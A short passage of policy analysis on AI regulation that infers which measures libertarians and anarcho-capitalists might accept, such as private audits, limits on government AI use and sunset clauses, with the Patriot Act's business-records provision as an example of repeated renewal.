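These entries are inferences from what each group has argued elsewhere. An anarcho-capitalist would reject any measure that required a law, leaving only wide access and private audits. Limits on government use of AI have the broadest support in principle, and Congress could pass them without creating a new agency.

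Libertarians could accept more of the other powers if those powers expired unless Congress renewed them. Expiry dates would address Higgs's point that governments keep what they gain in emergencies, though they would probably work slowly. For example, a section of the Patriot Act of 2001 that let investigators demand business records was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until it lapsed in March 2020.
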